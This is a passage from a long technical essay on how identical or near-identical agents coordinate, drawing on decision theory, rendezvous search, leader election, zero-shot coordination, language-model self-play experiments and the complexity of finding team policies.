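4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 2*p* − 3*p*².

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. If the copies were numbered, one could take option 1 and the other option 2, for a payoff of 2. So the game is worth 1 to exact duplicates, 4/3 to copies with coins, and 2 to copies who can tell themselves apart.

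A commenter on the post suggested flipping a fair coin, which would be worth 1.25, and then noticed that it wouldn't work, because in a deterministic universe duplicate coins in duplicate rooms land the same way. The duplicates would then get 0 or 1 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5, and would do better to choose option 2.

Under CDT, a duplicate must estimate what the other will do. If it expects the other to choose option 1 with probability *q*, option 1 is worth 2(1 − *q*) and option 2 is worth 1 + *q*, so option 1 is better when *q* is below one third. As in Richter's button game, a duplicate leaning towards either option expects the other to lean the same way, which makes switching better under CDT.

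Schwarz wanted CDT to recommend option 2 but couldn't see how it would. On a common account, the agent should ask what would have happened in the most similar possible world where it chose differently. Suppose both duplicates actually choose option 2. In the most similar world where the first chooses option 1, a small miracle occurs in its brain but not in the other's, so the other still chooses option 2 and they both get 2. But if the first duplicate actually chooses option 1, no miracle occurs and they both get 0. Schwarz wondered whether an agent may defend a choice on the grounds that it has a good chance of leading to an outcome that the agent is certain will never occur.

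A month later, Schwarz traced the puzzle to Richter's papers. The button game has the same structure. Its players get 10 euros if both push, 100 if only one pushes and −1,000 if neither does. Copies with private coins should each push with probability 110/119, or about 92 per cent, for an average of about 16.8 euros instead of the 10 they would get by always pushing.

That is also the confidence at which CDT is indifferent between pushing and holding back. The two numbers are equal because the best policy for copies to share is an equilibrium, and a player who tosses a coin in equilibrium must find both options equally good. For the same reason, the corresponding numbers in Schwarz's game are both one third. So CDT can endorse the best coin when the copies have one. Without a coin, CDT's indifference won't stop both copies from choosing the option that loses them 1,000 euros. Schwarz thought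 that appealing to randomization here was changing the subject.

He also described a version of the button game that is a problem for EDT. The other player may not be a copy, but each player is certain that the other is ideally rational. If pushing is the only rational choice, the partner will certainly push, so a player who holds back gets 100 euros instead of 10. EDT then recommends holding back, as CDT does, because a player's own lapse in rationality is no evidence that the partner will lapse too. But if holding back is also rational, the partner might hold back, and anyone who thinks the chance of that is above about 8 per cent should push.

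Schwarz tentatively answered that holding back needn't be irrational for someone confident enough that the partner will push, though such confidence would be strange. Exact copies following EDT avoid this difficulty, because a copy that holds back learns that the other has held back too.

### Trying again tomorrow

Agents who fail to meet can often try again. In a story Alpern tells, two friends have agreed to meet at the Mozart Café in Vienna on the first day of the year 2000. At the airport, each asks for a cab to the café and learns that four cafés have that name. Each friend picks one, and if they miss each other, each can choose the same café or another the next day.

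When nothing tells two people apart, they must follow the same strategy, each flipping their own coins, as if they had both read it in the same book. Weber, in *The Rendezvous Problem*, imagines that the book is *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The strategy can't be for the older person to wait, because the book's advice has to suit "all life forms". Two copies of an agent don't need a book, because they already share the same strategy.

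With two cafés and fair coins, the friends have an even chance of meeting each day. If *E* is the expected number of days, then *E* = 1 + ½*E*, so *E* is 2. No shared strategy can do better. After a miss, each friend can stay or switch, and they meet only if they do different things. If they miss again, they know they both stayed or both switched, so their situations still match and they have at most an even chance the next day. With a deterministic strategy, they would never meet after a first miss.

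With three cafés, friends who each go to a random one every day take 3 days on average to meet. Anderson and Weber (1990) found a faster strategy in *The rendezvous problem on discrete locations*. The friends can't agree that one will wait while the other searches, so each picks a role at random. If they miss each other on the first day, they divide the following days into blocks of two. In each block, each friend stays put with probability 1/3 or visits the other two cafés in random order with probability 2/3.

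| What the friends do in a block | Probability | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 1/9 | 0 |
| One stays and the other searches | 4/9 | 1 |
| Both search | 4/9 | 1/2 |

A block therefore succeeds with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. On average the friends go through half a failed block, which takes one day, and then meet 1½ days into the successful one, for a total of 2½ days after the first miss. They meet on the first day one time in three, so the overall average is 1 + ⅔ × 2½ = 8/3 days, or 2⅔.

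If they could have agreed beforehand who would wait, they would have needed only 1½ days after the first miss. Being unable to assign roles adds exactly one day, as it does with two cafés.

Anderson and Weber also claimed to have proved that no strategy beats this one for three cafés, but their proof contained an error. Weber found a correct proof in 2006 and published it in a journal in 2012. Weber (2009) explains in *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3* that the proof is difficult because many strategies, including choosing a random café every day, can't be improved by any small change.

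For a search lasting *k* days, Weber listed every possible sequence of moves and made a table of when two searchers following each pair of sequences would meet. A strategy assigns probabilities to the sequences, and its expected time is the resulting average over the table. He then built a second table whose entries are never larger than those in the first. He chose it so that its average has no false minimum, like a smooth bowl, and so that its lowest value equals what the Anderson–Weber strategy achieves on the first table. Any strategy averages at least as much on the first table as on the second, which proves that for every *k*, none can be faster than Anderson–Weber.

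The strategy minimizes the average time the friends take to meet, but it doesn't always give them the best chance of meeting by a given deadline. After four days of searching, they are still apart one time in nine, compared with one time in ten under another strategy.

Nobody knows the best strategy for the original four cafés. Under the Anderson–Weber strategy, each copy stays put about 32 per cent of the time and otherwise tours the other cafés, choosing each tour independently of earlier ones. The strategy takes about 3.42 days after the first miss. Weber (2009) improved on it in *The Anderson–Weber strategy is not optimal for symmetric rendezvous search on K4* by making later tours depend on earlier ones, which saves about 0.000147 days, or 13 seconds.

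*Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2026) gives a strategy that beats Anderson–Weber for any number of cafés from four up. It changes what a friend does when touring in all three blocks of a group of three. The third tour begins at the same café as the first two if they shared a starting café, and otherwise at a café where neither began. With four cafés, this saves just under two minutes.

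When the number of cafés *n* is large, random choice takes about *n* days, the Anderson–Weber strategy about 0.829*n*, and having one wait while the other searches about *n*/2. Having no roles therefore adds at most about 0.329*n* days, though a better strategy might reduce this. Cembrano and colleagues report a proof that, as *n* grows, no strategy without roles can take less than about 0.639*n* days, so having no roles adds at least about 0.139*n*. For any particular number of cafés above five, the proven minimum for this extra time is only *n*/2³⁶ days, where 2³⁶ is about 69 billion.

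### Why a telephone doesn't help

Talking doesn't help the copies on the errand split up if they are deterministic and have observed the same things. Each says, "I'll take A and you take B," and hears the other say the same thing at the same moment. Each then offers to swap, so both are now proposing to take B.

Computer scientists call this problem leader election. Identical processors have to make exactly one of themselves the leader. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, credits Angluin in 1980 with the classic result that processors in a ring can't do this if they start without distinct identities. The proof in another text, *Leader Election*, covers deterministic processors working in step. They all start in the same state, and in each round they send and receive the same messages and make the same calculation. They therefore finish each round in the same state, so if one declares itself leader,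 they all do.

A difference in position can break the tie. In a star-shaped network, the processor in the middle can lead. Distinct identities also work. Serial numbers were almost useless without a telephone, but with one they solve the problem completely. The copies read their numbers to each other, and the one with the lower number goes to A.

The same question came up in the comments on *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*. Bunthut argued that a message channel doesn't help with an exact copy, because you can work out what you would send and know that you would receive the same thing. A commenter who worked on distributed computing agreed that meeting and separating are different problems, but pointed out that private coins change the answer. Each copy tosses a coin ten times, turns the results into a number and reads it out. The numbers match only once in 1,024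 attempts. If each copy then decides by a single toss, they fail once in 2,048 attempts, so the errand is worth about 9.995.

Coins alone had been worth 5, and the telephone alone had been worth nothing. The coins make the copies differ, and the telephone lets each copy find out which side of the difference it is on.

One coin toss can be enough for a large group to match its choices. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) considers players whose strategies don't depend on how two options are labelled. Without communication, each player must choose each option half the time. If all of them can hear one designated leader, the leader tosses a coin and announces the result, and everyone follows it. But someone must already have designated the leader, and identical copies lack that kind of fact.

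Copies that can't communicate may still learn from how earlier attempts turned out. Leshno and Sudan (2013), in *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination*, describe two business travellers who are both sent to the same city on each trip, where there are always two equally good restaurants. They see afterwards where the other went, but they can't work out from meeting in Denver which restaurant to choose in Salt Lake City.

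Each traveller knows only a list of strategies that the other might be using. For every strategy on the list, there is also a mirror image that swaps the names of the options. No deterministic strategy on such a list can guarantee that the travellers will eventually start meeting every time. If one traveller uses a strategy and the other uses its mirror image, they miss each other in the first city. Each then sees the same history as the other with the names swapped, so they miss each other in every later city too. Leshno and Sudan can design strategies that use independent coin flips to eventually coordinate and then stay coordinated.

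Two copies on the unmarked street can do this simply, because they meet only when their coins land differently. Once they meet, one remembers going left and the other remembers going right. If each goes the same way the next day, they will meet again without tossing coins.

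## How alike the copies must be

So far the copies have been identical except in what they observe and how their coins land. Two real instances of an agent would usually differ a little more. One might have a faulty sensor, an older version of the software or less time to think. These differences do little harm when one shop is clearly better, but they can do a lot of harm when the shops are equally good.

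The mildest difference is a slip after the decision. Both copies decide on A, but each has a small chance *e* of taking a wrong turn and ending up at B, independently of the other. They meet if neither slips or if both do, so the basic game is worth

10[(1 − *e*)² + *e*²].

The expected payoff is 9.80 with a 1 per cent chance of slipping and 9.05 with a 5 per cent chance. The copies lose a bit more as they slip more often, but they have no reason to change their plan.

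Errors made while deciding can be worse. Suppose each copy estimates how much better it would be to meet at shop A than at shop B, and goes to the shop it estimates is better. The errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| How much better A really is | Chance that a given copy goes to A | Chance that they meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
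| 0.5 | 84% | 73% |
| 1 | 98% | 96% |
| 2 | 99.997% | 99.99% |

The copies almost never miss each other when meeting at shop A is worth 12 and meeting at shop B is worth 10. But if the shops are equal, the copies do no better than if each tossed its own coin to choose one. More careful estimates don't help, because the errors, however small, still determine where each copy goes. A shared tie-break doesn't help either, because it applies only when a copy's two noisy estimates are exactly equal, which almost never happens.

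The copies can fix this by applying the tie-break to near-ties too, with a rule such as "go to A unless B looks better by at least 2". If the shops are equal, a copy then goes to B only when its estimate is off by at least four standard deviations. But the copies also go to A when B is slightly better, and if B is better by exactly 2, each copy is again equally likely to go to either shop.

People can test how closely they match a near copy of themselves by remaking their own old decisions. Tobias Baumann took 25 positions with no obvious best move from online chess games he had played the month before, and chose again. He expected to agree with himself about 80 per cent of the time, but he picked the same move in only 10 of the 25. Another player tried this in 2020 with 144 positions from Othello games played in 2015. The new choice matched the old one in 57 per cent of positions, and in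 76 per cent the old move at least looked plausible. These two hobby experiments don't prove much, but they fit the pattern in the table.

### Spades and clubs

Two agents might also have the same aims but run different programs, perhaps because different people wrote them. Both would still compare 12 with 10 and go to the shop with the better coffee. If the shops are equally good and the agents' tie-breaks agree with probability *q*, the game is worth 10*q*. That is 10 for exact copies, 5 for programs whose tie-breaks are unrelated, and 0 if one program always picks the shop whose name comes first alphabetically and the other always picks the last.

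In Wei Dai's problem, copies numbered 1 and 2 each get $10 if they choose different options. The numbers have an obvious order, which makes "A if 1, B if 2" easy to think of. McAllister replied with a harder case, in which the experimenter labels one agent ♠ and the other ♣. Exact copies would still choose different options, because they represent the two symbols in the same way and so list the policies in the same order. Agents running different programs might order the symbols differently. If the ♠ agent follows "A if ♠, B if ♣" while the ♣ agent follows the reverse, both choose A and get nothing.

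Other commenters suggested following a convention. One proposed alphabetical order, which puts clubs before spades, while another said that card players conventionally put spades first. A web search then found 4,090 results for the suits listed from spades to clubs and 2,950 for the opposite order. If each agent had picked up its order from one of those results at random, the two would agree about 51 per cent of the time, barely more often than if they tossed coins. They could both adopt the more common order, but only if both thought to count the results.

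McAllister thought the problem would disappear if each agent could read the other's source code. Each could then work out how the other sorts the symbols. They would still need to agree on whose order to use, or each might switch to the other's. A rule such as "use the order of the shorter program" would settle this if both programs contained it.

None of this is necessary when one shop is better. Suppose each agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability *m*, whichever shop it chooses. Going to A is then worth 12*m* and going to B is worth 10*m*, so A is better even if the resemblance is weak. Two agents who reason this way will both go to A, so they are certain to meet even if each was only 60 per cent confident of a match. If the chance of a match differs between the shops, A is still the better choice as long as the chance there is more than five sixths of the chance at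 B.

### Counterfactuals or conditional probabilities

The calculation with *m* uses an agent's own choice as evidence about the other's. People who accept UDT disagree about whether it should work this way. To evaluate a policy π, an agent has to consider how things would go if its decision procedure produced π, and there are two ways to do so:

- Using conditional probabilities, the agent weights the value of each outcome *o* by *P*(*o* | the procedure produces π), as EDT would.
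- Using logical counterfactuals, it imagines the procedure producing π, changes whatever depends on that output, and holds everything else fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory in this form.

For exact copies the two methods agree, because both copies' actions depend on the same output. Some people prefer conditional probabilities because of how they handle near copies. No real agent can carry out UDT perfectly, so one might estimate expected payoffs from a random sample of possible outcomes while another might use rules of thumb. Strictly speaking, these agents compute different functions, so imagining a different output from one doesn't change the output of the other. An agent using logical counterfactuals may then treat its near copy as unrelated to it and defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent using conditional probabilities can take into account that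 both are approximating the same ideal. With the payoffs given earlier, it cooperates if it thinks the twins will make the same choice more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

How alike the copies are matters less in the coffee-shop game, because neither has a reason to let the other down. An agent that sees no link between itself and its near copy has to estimate where the other will go, as under causal decision theory. Two near copies that do this could both end up at the worse shop.

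Soares thinks two agents need to share only the calculation that settles the choice, as when two people recognize a stag hunt and both go for the stag. He contrasts this with two people who each have to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, and who get a bonus if they draw the same thing. What they draw depends on many personal details, so they probably won't match. By this standard, comparing 12 with 10 is simple enough for two imperfect agents to do identically. Critics of logical counterfactuals think this is still too brittle, since the agents would have to handle the simple problems in exactly the same way.

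Another reply is that the critics take the models too literally. An agent represents a computation in its model of the world to help predict the consequences of its choices, so it can represent two slightly different programs as one computation whenever the difference doesn't affect the decision. This seems right, but the agent then has to judge which programs are similar enough to count as one, and that is hard to distinguish from estimating how closely their choices are correlated.

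Deciding by conditional probabilities can also go wrong. In a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who treats smoking as evidence of the lesion might give it up for no benefit. A common answer is that smokers can already feel the craving, so they learn nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Some decision theorists still prefer logical counterfactuals because of a more complicated case called Troll Bridge, in which the agent's own logic makes an action look bad.

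MUPI, a formalism from 2025, explains cooperation among copies without logical counterfactuals. Its agent models each universe, itself included, as a program, and is uncertain which universe it is in and which policy it is running. When it considers going to A, it gives more weight to universes in which its policy sends it to A. If similar agents in those universes run similar policies, they are likely to go to A as well. The strength of this link depends on how similar the agents are, and the agent learns it by ordinary updating. The agent also updates on its observations, unlike UDT, which chooses a policy without updating on them.

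### Unequal time to think

Even two instances of one program can go to different shops if one of them thinks for longer. Suppose both know that meeting at shop A is worth 12 and meeting at shop B is worth 10. One copy has a spare hour and works out that meeting at a third shop, C, would be worth 14. If it goes to C, the two won't meet, because the other copy has had no time to find out about C.

Nesov objected to UDT's way of coordinating because instances with different resources stop making the same calculation. They then have to track how much computing each puts into the decision, or use a hierarchy of procedures for different budgets. He found this unnatural, especially for instances working on different problems with no other reason to match their resources. He thought instances should share only a definition of what they value and otherwise coordinate as unrelated agents would. But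 he said he was "utterly confused" about how to do this, and a commenter asked how he knew that unrelated agents could cooperate so widely.

He later suggested coordinating through a smaller shared core called an adjudicator, a decision procedure built from the agents' common knowledge about one another. Each agent runs it and lets it influence what they do. In the example, both copies know about A and B, so the adjudicator compares 12 with 10 and sends them to A. The copy that found C has to leave it out, much as a copy that wakes in the north has to leave out its location when it compares policies. The copies miss a chance at 14, but they get 12 instead of nothing.

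Choosing what to put in the core can be difficult. If it contains too little, it will find poor policies, and if it contains too much, the slower copy can't run it in time. The right amount also depends on who is in the group, so an agent might need a different adjudicator for each group it belongs to.

### Agents that were never copies

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski doubts that UDT has much to offer agents that don't start out as copies. He grants that UDT lets an agent coordinate with itself, since all its instances can go back to the same earlier beliefs, but unrelated agents may have no such beliefs in common. Each can choose the best policy from behind a veil of ignorance, but neither can tell which earlier beliefs the other is using.

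In the town with two districts, two agents with the same payoff can both follow UDT correctly and still never meet, because their original beliefs differ. Let each agent wake in the north with probability *n*. "Always north" is then worth 10 − 2(1 − *n*) and "always south" is worth 10 − 2*n*. An agent whose original beliefs put *n* at 60 per cent prefers "always north", by 9.2 to 8.8. One that started from 40 per cent prefers "always south" by the same margin. If both had lived in the town for years, they would probably have arrived at similar figures for *n*, but under UDT they choose from the point of view they had before they learned any of that.

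Demski thinks agents usually reach an equilibrium by learning from earlier play, real or imagined. Learning does not guarantee a good result, because repeated games have many equilibria, some of them terrible. But UDT agents that refuse to learn before choosing are less able to predict one another. They may also want to commit first, so that the others have to adapt. Two such agents would race to make a more complicated decision in less time.

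One commenter replied that no strategy can be best against every possible opponent, so a theory that handles part of the problem is still worth having. UDT does handle coordination among copies. Demski's argument applies to near copies only to the extent that their original beliefs, or their ways of ranking policies, differ.

### Partners trained apart

In machine learning, zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting separately trained agents to work together the first time they meet. Researchers usually test this by comparing self-play, where an agent plays with the partner it trained with, and cross-play, where it plays with a partner from another training run. The runs often use the same program and differ only in their random starting values, so the agents are near copies in a sense, having learned by the same method but with different histories.

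Hu and colleagues introduced the problem in 2020 with a game about levers. Two players each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but partners from separate training runs match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which they can both single out because it is the only one of its kind. Similarly, two near copies whose tie-breaks agree half the time should prefer a single tea room worth 6 to two coffee shops worth 10 each, because choosing a coffee shop would earn them only 5 on average.

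Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play, which randomly swaps options that the rules of the game treat alike. An agent trained this way can't learn to rely on any one of the nine matching levers, so it learns to pull the tenth. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, agents trained with other-play did better with human partners than agents trained by self-play. But agents trained with the basic version still scored 8 points less with separately trained partners than with the partners they had trained with.

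Part of this gap may come from ties between whole policies, according to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). In one example, two players each pull one of two levers, twice. They gain 1 in a round if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so both players start by choosing at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either policy has an expected score of ½, so other-play may learn either one. If one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, the expected score is −½.

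Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-break to other-play that picks the policy scoring highest on a fixed, randomly generated function. To test it, they trained 320 policies for this game and 320 for one other, then divided each set into ten groups of 32. Without the tie-break, partners from different groups often had incompatible policies. When the tie-break picked one policy from each group, partners came close to the best possible score. They also proved that other-play with a tie-break is optimal for players who share a learning algorithm but no labels.

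They weren't satisfied with this solution, because zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arrangements like agreeing on an arbitrary function. They suggested that designers should be able to agree only on general ideas, not on code or random seeds.

Some differences between programs have little effect on coordination. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied technical details of a program for other-play, such as the type of neural network and how its learning rate changed over time. They trained 176 policies using 22 versions of the program and kept the 11 versions that did well enough in self-play. In a cooperative game called Yokai, partners from separate runs of the same version scored 4.89 on average and partners from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. However, one team produced all the versions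 from the same base algorithm and tested them in a single game, so independently written programs could differ more.

### Language models playing themselves

Two instances of a language model are closer to being copies than two separately trained agents are, because they run the same network. But each instance usually chooses its words partly at random, independently of the other, and the two may get different instructions.

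Language models can match each other's answers about as well as people do. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models coordination questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how often two randomly chosen answers matched, on a scale where random guessing would score 1. On the Nottingham questions, people told to coordinate scored 2.18, while a group of Llama models scored 2.50 and a group of Qwen models 2.14. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families.

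Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then took the first option on the list. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options, so this tie-break failed whenever two instances saw them in different orders, though it would work for copies that see the same list. Other tie-breaks worked only among models. When asked to pick one of the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people in Nottingham mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

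Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, using about 53,000 one-shot games and 13 models. In each game, copies of one model played without communicating, knowing that the other players were the same model. On the paper's scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which everyone plays alike, and −1 is the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. Many smaller models also did well when copies had to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when copies had to choose differently, a problem much like that of the copies that needed to go to different shops.

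GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 even in the games that required different choices. In those games, two players with nothing to tell them apart could score little above 0, even with the best use of private coin flips. Sinishaw and colleagues say that the players had no index to break the tie, but they describe querying the two instances as Players 1 and 2. If the instances could see those numbers or tell whose payoffs were listed first, that would explain the high score.

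Only the 11 smaller models played games with two teams of two or three players each. The best score in the team coordination games with two actions was 0.13, and the two models that reached it did no better in most other games with three actions. A model that can predict one copy of itself may still be unable to work out how several copies will divide up.

Telling a model that it is playing itself can change what it does, even when that isn't true. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a common fund. In the two-player studies, telling them that the other player was themselves, when it was really another model, changed how much they contributed in five or six of nine pairings of instructions.

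It can also make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal for free by turning a light on or off, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can also refuse to guess, for a reward of 0.5. Partners who agree on what the light means can get 10, but those who don't are better off if Alice lets Bob see the animal, which guarantees 5.

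Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it did well when paired with itself. When it played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob, Gemini described this as the usual meaning, but GPT-5.2 concluded that a light naturally meant a dog. As Alice, GPT-5.2 let Bob see the animal about 75 per cent of the time. After Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical instance, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog. The light then gave Bob no information, and if cats and dogs are equally likely, guessing scores 0 on average.

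GPT-5.2 was right that a copy would share any convention it had, but it didn't have one. To rely on a shared habit here, a copy has to know what it would do in the other role. Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving different models the same written principles for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. The models then consistently let Bob see the animal and earned 5, half of what they could have earned by agreeing on what the light meant.

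## The cost of finding the best policy

UDT defines which policy is best for the copies, but finding that policy is a separate problem. The north-south town had only four policies, so a copy could easily compare them all, but the number of policies grows quickly in larger problems.

A policy assigns one of *k* actions to each of *m* possible observations, so there are *k*^*m* policies. Each new yes-or-no fact that a copy might learn doubles the number of observations and so squares the number of policies.

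| Yes-or-no facts a copy learns | Possible observations | Policies with two shops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1024, a number with 309 digits |

A long list of policies isn't always hard to search. Someone who acts alone and learns ten yes-or-no facts also has 2^1024 policies, but she can find the best one by choosing between the two shops separately for each of the 1,024 combinations of facts. Copies can't split up the work this way, because whether a copy that sees a red bus should go north depends on where the other copy would go if it saw a blue one.

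### Why there is no general shortcut

A working version of UDT1.1 would have even more policies to choose from, because a useful agent acts more than once. Suppose the agent has |*A*| actions and makes one of |*O*| possible observations at each of *n* steps. It then has roughly |*O*|^*n* possible histories and |*A*|^(|*O*|^*n*) policies. The naive method scores every policy, so its running time is double-exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with *n*.

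No cleverer method can do much better in every possible environment. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's whole policy, rewards exactly one policy and punishes all the others. Scoring a wrong policy shows only that it is wrong, so the agent may have to try nearly all of them. Describing an arbitrary environment of this kind takes more numbers than there are policies, because the agent's whole policy can affect what happens after every history. An agent that knew this description from the start would need to have absorbed an implausibly large amount of data before its first observation.

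Two copies looking for each other have an easier problem. Each acts once, so each play of the game depends on only two entries in their policy. With ten facts, there are about a million pairs of observations and four pairs of actions for each, so about four million numbers describe the whole game.

But finding the best policy from those numbers may still be hard. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem, where teammates see different things and each act once, is NP-hard. That means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no known method stays fast as they grow. *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* shows that when two agents must always meet a specification without communicating, the difficulty depends on how many options each agent has.

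### Planning over many steps

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) studies teams of agents that share a reward and act over many steps, with each agent making its own observations. It proves that for two or more agents, deciding whether the team can reach a given score is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess an answer and only had to check it.

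No algorithm can solve such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case, any algorithm most likely needs double-exponential time. For a single agent that sees only part of its situation, the known exact methods take exponential time.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle provides several types of square tile, with rules about which types can be neighbours, and asks whether they can fill a grid. In the game, chance picks two squares of the grid, and each agent learns the position of one of them, a bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile. They lose a point if they do any of the following:

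- name different tiles for the same square
- name the wrong tile for the top-left corner
- name tiles that break the rules for two neighbouring squares.

Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be certain of never losing a point only if both use the same correct tiling of the whole grid. The result therefore applies to copies too. On a grid 1,024 squares wide, 40 bits are enough to identify both agents' squares, but a policy has to assign tiles to more than a million squares.

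Bernstein and colleagues assume that the planner has complete tables of probabilities and rewards, and that the game has fewer steps than possible states. Their result is about the worst case, so many particular games may be easy. The 2002 journal version shows that planning is just as intractable when the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole situation, even with only two agents.

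### Policies that treat like things alike

Other results cover games small enough to write out as a full payoff table. If the players share a payoff and can each have a different strategy, the best combination is easy to find by scanning the table for the largest number. Copies often can't use that combination, because it may give different actions to players who can't tell themselves apart.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example much like the game with ten levers. Two players each choose a colour. Matching on yellow, blue or green is worth 12, and matching on red is worth 10. If each player chooses red with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the other three colours, their expected payoff is 10*r*² + 4(1 − *r*)², which is highest at *r* = 1, so they should always choose red.

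That calculation was easy because symmetry reduced four colours to two groups. Tewolde and colleagues show that an equilibrium respecting a game's symmetries is quick to find whenever only a few such groups remain. But in general, finding one in a game with a shared payoff is CLS-complete, which makes it as hard as gradient descent, the problem of following a slope until it levels out. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Tewolde and colleagues proved the hardness for games with five interchangeable players, and Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, proved it for two.

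These results are about finding any equilibrium that respects the symmetries. The best such equilibrium is probably harder to find. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies forgetful players such as the absent-minded driver, whose position is much like that of several copies. Finding a policy that a thirder following CDT would accept is CLS-complete. Finding the best policy to choose in advance is NP-hard, and so is approximating it.

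### An imagined coordinator

Copies can shorten the search by using what they all know. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who knows only the information common to all the agents. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule for turning its private observation into an action. The coordinator doesn't need to exist, because each agent can work out the prescriptions for itself.

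In one example, two agents see the same yes-or-no signal, and each also sees a private yes-or-no signal before choosing between two actions. Each agent has 16 possible policies, so there are 256 pairs of policies. The coordinator can handle the two values of the common signal separately. For each value, each agent has four possible prescriptions, which gives 16 pairs, so the coordinator has 32 pairs to check instead of 256.

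*Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (Sudhakara and Nayyar, 2023) adapts this method to agents that must share a policy. The coordinator gives every agent the same prescription. If the agents act over several steps, the coordinator also tracks what they are likely to have seen privately, and finds the best prescriptions by working backwards from the last step.

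This could save the copies a lot of work. Suppose both copies know seven of the ten facts in the coffee-shop game, and each learns the other three privately. The seven common facts can turn out in 128 ways. In each case, a copy has 8 possible private observations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 prescriptions that don't use coins. The whole search covers 128 × 256 = 32,768 prescriptions instead of 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. A copy that already knows the common facts has to compare only 256.

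The method saves nothing if all ten facts are private. It also requires that what the copies would do in one common case does not affect the payoff in another. Counterfactual Mugging does not meet this requirement, because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

Agents in an ordinary team can often simplify the problem by ignoring old private observations that no longer matter, but this can fail for copies, which must all use the same policy. One standard argument for this simplification relies on replacing a rule that uses an old observation with the average behaviour the rule produces. In an example from Sudhakara and Nayyar, two agents start with the same rule but act differently in the first round. After the replacement, one takes an action with probability 5/12 and the other takes it with probability 7/20, even though both currently see the same thing, so they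 no longer share a policy.

When the copies need private coins, the coordinator has to choose probabilities, so there is no finite list of prescriptions to check.

### Searching nearby policies

A copy can start with any policy and try to improve it, instead of looking for the best policy directly. It needs a way to score policies and a set of small changes to consider. In each round, it scores the policy each change would produce and adopts the best improvement, stopping when no change raises the score. With two shops and ten facts, if each change alters the response to one observation, the copy has to score 1,024 alternatives per round.

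The search may stop at a poor equilibrium. Suppose each district in the north-south town has six streets, and each copy learns which street it woke up on. The search starts from "nearest shop", which is worth 5. If copies on one southern street go north instead, the average falls to about 4.97. By symmetry, switching the choice on any one of the other eleven streets lowers the average by the same amount, so the search stops at 5, although "always north" is worth 9.

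With only four streets in each district, the first change would have raised the average to about 5.06, and further changes would have raised it to 9. The six-street search would also have succeeded if it could change two streets at once, but it would then have had to score 66 more policies in the first round.

Emmons and colleagues describe a game in which the starting point matters even more. Ten robots get 1 if they all take action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes *b* and the rest take *c*, and nothing otherwise. If the robots share a policy, they should all take *a*. But a search that starts with robots choosing only between *b* and *c* will settle on a one-in-ten chance of *b*, which is worth about 0.39. Adding a small chance of *a* lowers this value, so the search stays there.

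### Choosing one action at a time

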